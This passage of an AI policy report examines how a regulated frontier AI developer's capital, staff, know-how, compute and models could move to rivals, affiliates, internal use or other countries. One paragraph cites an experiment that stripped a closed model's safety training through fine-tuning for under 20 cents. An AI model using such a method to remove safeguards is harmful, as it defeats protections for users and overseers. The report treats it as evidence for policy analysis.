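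Investors also stayed with Anthropic at the time, so its shares gained value. It raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion on February 12, two weeks before the government turned against it. In April, with the Pentagon's designation in force, Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). The most recent funding round valued the company at $965 billion (Morningstar, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*). A halt on training would threaten Anthropic's growth far more than the Pentagon's ban did, and new money would then probably go to rivals. Money already invested would stay, because a shareholder who sells only passes the shares to somebody else. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still held $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That is nearly twice the $70.7 billion of obligations, mostly for computing,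 that fall due in the year from September 30 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Investors with stakes in several developers, such as Microsoft, which owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, may not need to move any money.

### Know-how

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control chips more easily than the other inputs to AI. A chip is a physical object, and its owner can keep others from using it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one company's use of them doesn't prevent another's.

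The leakage rate therefore works badly for know-how, since there is no decrease at the restricted developer to divide by.

A developer cannot take back know-how once rivals have it, even if it rehires the people who left. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer the following year. All eight researchers eventually left Google. One of them, Noam Shazeer, co-founded Character.AI and returned to Google through a 2024 deal, by which time every competitor was using the transformer.

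Leading labs now keep more of their methods secret, so more of what a rival could learn comes from hiring their staff. Courts can punish a company for using a stolen secret or order it to stop, but an engineer who changes jobs will still remember that a certain approach failed after three months of work. It would be hard to prove that the new employer avoided the same mistake because of what the engineer remembered.

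Rivals can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 generating 52,000 instructions and answers with an OpenAI model, and less than $100 on computing to train a small published model from Meta on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as OpenAI's model in a small blind comparison, though it was much weaker on harder tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

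How much rivals can gain through distillation depends on the order. If a regulator forbids a developer to sell a model, rivals can no longer collect its answers, though they keep those they have. If the regulator halts training but allows sales, rivals can still imitate the developer's best model while the developer cannot build the next one. These effects follow from how distillation works, but nobody has observed them under an order.

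Publishing a model's weights passes on the most, because other people can then adapt the model and even remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through its customization service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. OpenAI can withdraw that service, but nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them.

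Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users toward tools that nobody monitors. The paper cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned. The survey is good evidence that people get around an employer's ban, but weaker evidence about a government's order to a developer. Such an order removes the tool at its source, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 did for nearly three weeks.

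A competitor can build on published weights instead of training a model from scratch. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller models it had made by training Meta's and Alibaba's published models on R1's answers. A later order restricting Meta could not have changed the models DeepSeek had already built from Meta's.

### Speed and reversibility

The table ranks the inputs from fastest to slowest. The times come from the cases above, and the last column is entirely inference.

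| Input | Time to reach a rival | What the restricted developer gets back afterwards | What a halt on training would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Hours | Nothing | Stop new releases and leave old ones in use |
| Researchers | Days to months | Some of the people, but not what they taught the rival | Drive out training specialists first |
| Model outputs | Weeks | Nothing | Leave rivals free to copy the model still on sale |
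| New capital | Weeks to months | Most of it, if investors regain confidence | Send new investment to rivals |
| Rented compute | One month to several years | The chips, once the rival's lease ends | Free some chips, fewer if sales continue |

Compute moves to rivals more slowly than staff or know-how, and it is easier to recover. The restricted developer may still have to wait to get it back, because a rival that signs a three-year chip lease during a six-month halt keeps the chips for at least two and a half years after the halt ends. The rival also keeps any model it trained on them.

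The length of a halt therefore affects compute and staff differently. A six-week halt would end before a 90-day notice period ran out, and the developer would have good reason to keep chips it expected to need again. But six weeks is long enough for a worried researcher to accept a competitor's offer. To limit this loss, a regulator could say at the outset when the halt would end and what work could continue, which would give the people who train models a reason to wait.

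## Can a restricted developer carry on through a subsidiary, a partner or its own internal use?

Restricted work can also move to a company that is not a rival, such as the developer's parent or a partner that already hosts its models. If an order forbids only the release of a model, the developer's own researchers can keep using it.

### Which company the order names

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, Google sells access to them, and Alphabet owns both companies. The three are separate legal entities, so an order that named only Google DeepMind might leave Google free to sell the models.

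An injunction from an American federal court against a developer also binds its officers, employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it. The injunction should therefore cover a sister company set up to take over the forbidden work, but it is less likely to cover one that was already doing similar work on its own account.

Partners are harder to bind because they often have their own rights. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's technology and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. If a regulator forbade OpenAI to sell a model, Microsoft could argue that its sales were still lawful. In a joint venture, each owner can claim that the other is in control.

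Anthropic's customers faced a version of this problem in June 2026. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm advised companies to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the two suspended models through a managed service or a secondary platform. It gave no example of a provider doing so, but its advice implies that customers may not know which company runs the model they use.

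### How bank law treats a group of companies

Bank regulators have long had to deal with corporate groups, which can arrange their business so that losses fall on an insured bank. Prompt corrective action rules therefore require a parent company to guarantee its weak bank's recovery plan. Under the statute, in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. The parent owes at most 5 percent, or less if a smaller sum would bring the bank up to standard. If the bank weakens further, the regulator can force the parent to sell an affiliate that is close to insolvency and endangers the bank. The guarantee is meant to stop owners from taking a bank's profits in good years and leaving its losses to the deposit insurance fund.

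*Loss Sharing Rules for Bank Holding Companies* (Bradley and Jones, 2007) describes the Federal Reserve's "source of strength" policy, which from 1987 required a parent company to use whatever it had to support its banks. In 1988 the Fed ordered MCorp, a Texas group, to put all its available assets into its failing banks. MCorp did not comply, and regulators closed 20 of its 25 banks in March 1989. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the Fed had no power to order this, because the transfer would waste the parent's assets and violate its duty to shareholders. The Supreme Court then decided that the lower courts had lacked jurisdiction, which left the question open. In 2010 Congress wrote the parent's duty to support its banks into statute.

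A bank can also be liable for the losses of another bank in its group. In 1988 the FDIC lent $1 billion to the two main banks of First RepublicBank, a Texas group, on condition that their affiliates guaranteed the loan. The lead bank failed that July, the FDIC called in the guarantees, and all the remaining banks in the group failed. Other groups then refused to sign such guarantees, so Congress made them compulsory in 1989. Under *12 USC 1815* (OpenJurist), an insured bank must repay the FDIC's losses on any failed bank under common control with it, if the FDIC sends the bill within two years of the loss. Two banks are under common control if one controls the other or the same company controls both. The rule is meant to stop a group from piling its losses into one bank, letting it fail and keeping the profitable ones.

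An example from Bradley and Jones shows how the two liabilities differ. A bank with $9.8 billion in assets is $100 million short of its required capital. Under prompt corrective action, its parent owes the full $100 million, because that is less than 5 percent of the bank's assets ($490 million). If the bank fails anyway and costs the FDIC $500 million, the FDIC can bill the sister bank for the full amount. The sister bank has only $100 million of capital, so it fails too, and the FDIC recovers a fifth of its loss. The FDIC cannot send this bill to the parent or to nonbank affiliates.

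Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act limit what a healthy bank may do for its affiliates. According to the Federal Register's *Transactions between member banks and their affiliates* (2002), these rules limit the bank's risk and its ability to pass on to its affiliates the subsidy it gets from borrowing cheaply with federal backing.

The Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* limits a bank's loans to an affiliate, together with its guarantees for that affiliate and its purchases of assets from it, to 10 percent of the bank's capital and surplus. The limit for all affiliates combined is 20 percent. A loan to an affiliate that is secured by shares needs collateral worth 130 percent of the loan. A loan to an outsider counts toward the limits if the money ends up benefiting an affiliate. A shareholder controls a company if it holds at least 25 percent of any class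 of voting shares, though the Fed can also find that a smaller shareholder has a controlling influence.

The Federal Reserve's *Section 23B. Restrictions on Transactions with Affiliates* also requires a bank to deal with its affiliates on market terms, including when it provides them with services.

None of these rules stops a finance company under the same parent from making the loans that a restricted bank has to turn away. Section 23A only limits how much of the bank's money can fund them. For AI, a similar rule could limit how much compute a restricted developer lends to its affiliates, or how many of its engineers work for them. A market-terms rule would make it easier to spot a developer that licensed a model to its parent for almost nothing. Neither rule would have much effect on an affiliate that already had its own chips and a copy of the model, because it would need nothing more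 from the developer.

### Affiliates in AI law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires AI developers to publish safety information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to a large frontier developer, one that "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly.

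Under SB 53, a laboratory with $20 million in sales counts as large if a retailer with $5 billion in sales owns it. Including the owner's sales prevents a group from escaping the heavier duties by moving its research into a company with no revenue. A critic of the bill objected in Out of Control's *More on SB 53* that the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. An industrial company with a small AI division can therefore qualify as large, while an independent laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing does not. The definitions may change, because the California Department of Technology has to review them, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

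SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, but its duties fall on the company that trained the model. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party but does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a developer that hands a model to its sister company has deployed it. This ambiguity matters less in a disclosure law like SB 53 than it would in a ban that used the same definitions.

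Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulation might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They consider the objection that a developer could split this spending among several companies to keep each one below the threshold. They reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one. For example, courts can hold owners responsible for a sham company, and banking regulators test for common control. They also argue that, with so few companies at the frontier, any attempt to split one up would be obvious.

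Looking behind a company's legal form works well against a developer that splits itself up. It works less well against partners, because Microsoft is not a sham company and has its own reasons for selling OpenAI's models. Courts also usually do this only after a dispute has reached them, which can take years. A common-control test written into the order would apply from the first day.

Export law has gone further. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists foreign companies that others need a license to supply with certain American goods and technology. These limits generally did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any foreign company that listed companies own 50 percent or more, counting their stakes together. For example, a chip designer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent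 by another would face the same limits as its owners.

The 50 percent rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the truce as well. The rule therefore remains suspended as of early December 2026.

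A newer rule depends on where the parent has its headquarters. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to certain customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered even if BIS has never listed it. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around its limits by using data centers in third countries.

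The table compares the tests.

| Rule | Which companies count as linked | Effect of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Section 23A | One controls the other or both have the same controlling owner; control starts at 25% of voting shares, or less if the Fed finds a controlling influence | Limits on loans and other dealings |
| Bank cross-guarantee | Insured banks under common control | Each pays for the other's failure |
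| California's SB 53 | Companies under common control, with no percentage given | Revenues count together |
| 50 percent export rule (suspended) | Foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | The same license requirements as the owners |
| November 2026 chip rule | Companies with an ultimate parent based in China or another embargoed country | A license for chips in data centers that serve them |

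Two companies can be affiliates under one of these tests and not under another. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI. If that stake carried a matching share of the votes, the two would be affiliates under section 23A's test but not under a 50 percent test. Under SB 53, the answer would depend on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in practice.

### Do group-wide rules punish the wrong businesses?

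Critics of group-wide rules object that they make healthy businesses pay for a sister company's faults. This happened to Maine National Bank, which was solvent when its affiliate, Bank of New England, failed in 1991, according to court records on Justia. The FDIC sent it a cross-guarantee bill for $1 billion, as American Banker's *Capital Briefs* reported, and took it over when it could not pay. A trustee sued on behalf of the shareholders, arguing that the government had taken the bank without compensation. He lost his appeal in the Federal Circuit (*Branch v. United States*, 1995), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Also in 1995, another appeals court upheld a cross-guarantee bill in a case brought by Connecticut's Meriden Trust (Justia).

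The FDIC has used this power sparingly. By its own count (FDIC 2009), it had billed affiliates in about six cases since 1989, all in the early to mid-1990s. It bills them only when that costs the insurance fund least. When an unrelated buyer acquires the sister bank, the FDIC will usually consider giving up the claim in return for part of the sale price (FDIC), so an innocent affiliate can survive under a new owner.

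The other objection is that investors will stay away. Bradley and Jones report critics' fears that the source-of-strength policy would make it harder for banks to raise capital and would discourage other companies from owning them. They also cite a 2004 study by Ashcraft, which found that troubled banks in groups with several banks were more likely to get money from their parents than independent banks were, and recovered faster. But the study looked at parents that already owned banks, so it could not show how many investors avoided banks because they feared having to rescue them.

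Group-wide rules for AI could do less damage if they limited activities instead of imposing financial liability. If a regulator made Alphabet pay for Google DeepMind's mistakes, the money might come from YouTube, whereas if it forbade every Alphabet company to train or sell a particular model, YouTube would lose only the features that relied on that model.

It is hard to restrict a developer's affiliates without discouraging investment, because the cloud companies that finance AI developers also compete with them. If an order stopped OpenAI and its affiliates from training, and counted any company with a stake of 25 percent or more as an affiliate, Microsoft might have to stop training its own models too. That would close one route for leakage, but it would also give future investors a reason to keep their stakes below 25 percent or invest elsewhere. A 50 percent threshold would deter fewer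 investors but leave more of them free to take up the restricted work. A regulator could instead restrict partners only in how they use what they received from the restricted developer. Microsoft could then keep training its own models but could not sell a model that OpenAI had to withdraw.

A partner that had learned from the withdrawn model could still use that knowledge in its own models, and so could a company that had made a license-and-hire deal with the developer.

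### Internal use

An order against releasing a model still lets the developer's staff use it. This use stays inside the company, so it is not leakage, but it can defeat the order because the unreleased model can help build the next one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them edit the company's code or launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive had already said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code.

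Whether internal use matters depends on the purpose of the order. If a regulator wants to keep a hacking tool away from criminals, use by the developer's own staff does little harm as long as nobody steals the model. If the regulator wants to slow frontier AI development, a ban on sales could speed it up, because chips that served customers become available for research. Anthropic uses roughly a quarter of its computing to serve customers. Moving that to research would give its researchers a third more computing power, though the company could not pay for it for long without sales.

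The June order against Anthropic did limit internal use, but only for the company's foreign employees.

Kwon and Casper compared how three laws and one bill treated internal use as of January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53. The bill was the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What the regulator learns | Main gap |
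|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers | The same, and only models with a link to New York |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
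| Federal Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Partly | Code, data and model weights on request | The ban on unapproved deployment applies only outside the developer's custody |

The three American texts would not by themselves stop a developer from using a model that a regulator had barred from sale. In California and New York, a large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the developer decides what counts as extensive use. The summaries it files do not have to include the underlying test results, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them.

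The federal bill would let regulators demand a company's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about. When a developer sells a model, customers and outside researchers soon discover what it can do, but nobody outside the company sees a model used only internally.

SB 53's definition of deployment also excludes giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Without that exception, a developer would have to publish the required report before an independent tester could examine an unreleased model. But if a ban on deployment used the same definition, a partner could work with the model as long as development remained the main purpose.

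Internal models also change constantly. A developer might assess a model in January, train it further on company code every day in February, and connect it to more internal tools. By March the model could be much more capable, even if the developer had judged each change too small to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would avoid some of this problem, because a developer would report at regular intervals on any model it was training, storing or deploying, and nobody would have to decide when an experiment had become a deployment.

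A regulator can prohibit internal use in its order, and ARI's proposed emergency power would cover a model's use as well as its release. The order would probably have to allow some work on the model, since the developer cannot repair a fault without running it. To tell repair from ordinary research, inspectors would need to see the developer's usage logs. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear regulation as a precedent, where on-site inspectors can see monitoring data as it comes in.

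## Can a restricted developer, or its work, move abroad?

Governments enforce their orders most easily at home, so a restricted developer has reason to look abroad. It could move the whole company, or stay and run its models in foreign data centers. If it does neither, a foreign competitor may still take its business. Warnings that regulation will drive AI overseas usually don't distinguish these cases, even though a government that can easily keep a company from leaving may have no power over a foreign competitor.

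### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a leading developer from moving abroad, and probably would. The essay considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether, which would have to take its chips, staff, money and know-how with it. Renting computers overseas from Amazon or Microsoft would not be enough, because the US government can give orders to both.

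The president could use two powers against a developer that tried to move abroad, without asking Congress. Under the Export Administration Regulations, shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner is only moving its own equipment. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company could hardly move without such transactions, since it would have to lease foreign offices, for instance. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison. Smugglers do get chips out, often a few thousand at a time, but a frontier developer would have to move millions while the government and the press watched.

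The developer could abandon its chips and start again abroad, but Redwood Research expects that it would fall behind the frontier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Chipmakers elsewhere depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer. The company's models would fit on a few hard drives, but a new company abroad that released a frontier model without a long training run would immediately attract suspicion.

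The June order against Anthropic supports the part of this argument about models. It covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States," according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). A government that can stop a company from letting foreigners use a model can presumably also stop it from sending the model to Toronto. But in November the department formally abolished its export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster, so Washington would probably need another specific order to make such a transfer illegal.

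The emergency powers are less certain than the essay suggests. In 2020 federal judges blocked an attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA because Congress had exempted personal communications and informational materials from the act. TikTok won its first injunction within weeks. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too. Courts have also ruled that the act does not allow tariffs, though Redwood Research replies that a tariff is a tax, not a ban on a transaction.

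A slow departure would be harder to stop, because a company could put each new office and data center abroad and every step would look like ordinary growth. Redwood Research still expects a backlash, and cites a Biden-era rule as a sign of political will. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule would have required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. But the Trump administration dropped it. Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is now.

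Other governments encourage developers to move gradually. After Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, British officials sketched proposals to attract the company, including a larger London office and a second stock-market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. One person familiar with the discussions called the listing aspirational and unlikely, PYMNTS reported. Neither step would have freed Anthropic from American orders, because it would still have been an American company dependent on American data centers.

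The essay's argument also depends on the developer's size. A start-up that rents its computing has no chips to export and may have few staff to move, so it could leave before the US government noticed. Such a company is seldom at the frontier, so losing it would do little to undermine an order about frontier models. Its departure could matter more for a rule about abilities that are cheap to reproduce.

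### Companies that have moved

Large companies in other industries have changed countries partly to get a different regulator. Nordea, the biggest bank in the Nordic region, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki in 2018, after Sweden proposed to raise the fees banks pay toward the cost of handling bank failures. Sweden did not stop Nordea from merging its Swedish parent company into a Finnish one, and the bank's branches, customers and most of its staff stayed where they were. A company can therefore change its supervisor without moving much of its work, if its home government allows it.

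The clearest case in AI is Manus, a Chinese start-up whose software agent can research a market or write code with little supervision. In mid-2025 its owners moved control of the business from Beijing to a Singapore company under a Cayman Islands holding company. They took 40 core engineers to Singapore and laid off the other 80 employees, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The founders wanted American investors, and the move may also have made it easier to get Nvidia's chips (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). In December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion.

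On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence order telling Meta and Manus to undo the sale. It was the first time China had used its security rules on foreign investment to reverse a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The firm notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, so the new Singapore address gave no protection. China also had export controls on technology and rules on sending data abroad, but neither would have let it reverse a change of ownership.

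China could enforce the order because it still had leverage over Manus's founders and Meta. It had barred the two founders from leaving the country, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertising in China, which Semafor suggested might make it reluctant to fight. At the start of June, Meta cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

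The order reversed the sale but did not require Manus to return to Beijing. If the founders had stayed abroad and the buyer had earned nothing in China, the Chinese government would have had much less leverage over them. The United States would have more leverage than China over a developer that moved abroad, because few buyers or banks can do without American business.

Exit controls may also lead founders to start their companies elsewhere. Gordon writes that Chinese founders lose access to American money and chips if they stay, and draw scrutiny from Beijing if they leave later. Some may therefore start in Singapore or the United States, because exit controls can't hold a company that was never in the country. American founders have less reason to start abroad, because they would be moving away from most of the money and chips.

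### Renting chips in other countries

A foreign data center is little use to a developer whose own government has restricted it by name, because the order binds the company wherever its computers are. Foreign data centers help when a restriction applies to a place or a shipment. For example, American export rules for years limited the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia and use them over the internet from Beijing.

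In early November, Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was still looking for such chips and sought remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It mainly wanted to run existing models but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. By then Nvidia had required 51 percent of its overseas cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

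Since November 19, a rule has required data centers worldwide to get a license to provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies to the chips because export regulations govern goods and technology more easily than services. It also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for Chinese customers. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." That threat matters mainly to data centers that plan to buy more Nvidia chips.

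"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the threshold. If each averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which several laws and proposals begin to regulate a model. The rule therefore prevents almost all frontier training abroad. A Chinese developer could still answer customers' requests from many small sites, but the sites could not be linked, because the rule counts linked data centers as one.

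The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Commerce Department cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips.

The rule had an immediate effect on at least one deal. Moonshot dropped a $150 million plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week that Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. If the top score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, a developer that releases a model every six months falls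 7 points further behind before its next release, and one that releases every year falls 14 points further behind.

Chinese-made chips cannot quickly fill the gap. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, and a country can spread its compute over many.

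Smuggled chips are a bigger leak. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts with its share of cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. Gomes cites a much smaller network, which had smuggled at least $160 million worth, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each, before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. The estimate weakens Redwood Research's point that smugglers work in small batches, since enough small batches add up to a large developer's fleet. But the smuggled chips reached China through many sellers, whereas an emigrating American company would be moving chips that its own government could find.

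Nvidia's overseas quota and the new rule both raise the reward for smuggling. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by early November, according to Downing. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal for 32 servers with these banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, 32 servers hold a few hundred chips, far too few to replace what Moonshot was seeking abroad.

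### China's draft controls

China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

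The draft could give Beijing a more direct way to stop a move like Manus's, since moving restricted technology to Singapore would itself need approval. It would also make foreign data centers less useful to Chinese companies, because a developer that runs a closed model on rented chips in Indonesia has to install the model there. Both governments would then be restricting this practice, the United States to keep its chips from Chinese developers and China to keep its models at home. The draft would constrain developers much less if they publish their models, as Moonshot does.

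It would do nothing to stop work from leaking into China, because a foreign customer who loses an American model could still open an account with a Chinese developer.

### When a company can choose its regulator

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a trade-off that governments and companies face when countries compete over AI rules. If companies can choose among different countries' rules, they do business wherever the rules suit them best, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. If each country insists on its own rules for everyone, regulation fragments and a company has to satisfy every country's rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but they also expect the high stakes to pull countries toward isolation.

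How easily a company can choose depends mostly on what a rule attaches to.

| The rule attaches to | Example | How a developer could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The place where the work happens | British copyright law, applied to training | Train in another country |
| The company | The June 2026 order to Anthropic | Emigrate, if the home government allows it |
| The origin of the technology | American chip rules, China's draft controls | Use technology from elsewhere |
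| The market where the product is sold | The EU's AI Act | Stop selling there |

A rule that covers only work done in one country is the easiest to avoid. The photo agency Getty Images sued the image-model developer Stability AI in London for training on its pictures. Getty dropped the training claim during the 2025 trial because it could not show that any training happened in Britain. Stability did not have to move its headquarters out of London, since the training computers were abroad.

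A rule tied to a market applies even to companies that have no office there. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. A developer that earns $3 billion a year in Europe and would spend $500 million on compliance will comply. If a country where it earns $100 million adopted the same rule, the developer would probably leave. Companies have tried to use the prospect of leaving as a threat. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming law, and a few days later he said it had no plans to go. Meta went further in July 2024, when it withheld an image-capable model from Europe because it found the rules there unpredictable.

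Large markets can therefore bind companies that exit controls could not reach, but a market rule mostly protects the people in that market. Meta's model was still available elsewhere, and a developer that gives up Europe can continue its research at full speed. To slow frontier development, a regulator needs power over the company, its chips or its home country. Otherwise it has to rely on the developer needing the market too much to leave.

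### Does regulation hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to restricting AI developers is that foreign competitors, usually Chinese ones, will overtake them. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Google wrote in the same consultation that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both as examples of companies using national security to argue against rules.

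The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reports in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to a year's work by 355 engineers. American companies paid 83 percent of fines under Europe's privacy law while supplying only 10 percent of Europe's imports of information and communications services. The EU designated five American companies under the Digital Markets Act and only one Chinese service. ITIF also cites a RAND finding that Chinese language models' global market share rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1.

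These numbers support a narrower claim than ITIF makes. The 355 engineers were about half a percent of Meta's workforce, and the fines and the Digital Markets Act concern privacy and competition more than AI. The jump after R1 was too sudden for any Western rule to explain, and it was largest in developing countries, where European rules mostly do not apply. The more likely reason is that R1 was a cheap, good model that anyone could download.

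Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that giving up safety rules to win a race defeats its own purpose. A lead gained through deregulation doesn't last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. Data up to early 2025 show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrinking from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Rules also cost less than companies say, since clear ones reduce uncertainty and attract investment. And deregulation makes a country less safe, because its rivals soon get the same capabilities without safeguards. Abiri expects this to help hackers and propagandists first, then people trying to build biological weapons, and eventually to leave governments with systems they cannot control.

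The argument about cost is the least useful for judging a sanction on one company. Abiri draws on research about environmental rules, some of which found that regulation had little effect on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. A car company can meet an emissions standard by redesigning its engine, but a developer ordered to stop training cannot comply by redesigning its product.

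A short lead can be used to argue for or against restricting developers. If China is only months behind, a country gains little by sacrificing safety to stay ahead, but it can also lose its lead within months if it stops. If every American developer stopped for a year, a Chinese company could take the lead after about seven months, based on Epoch AI's average gap, or after about three, based on Raschka's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

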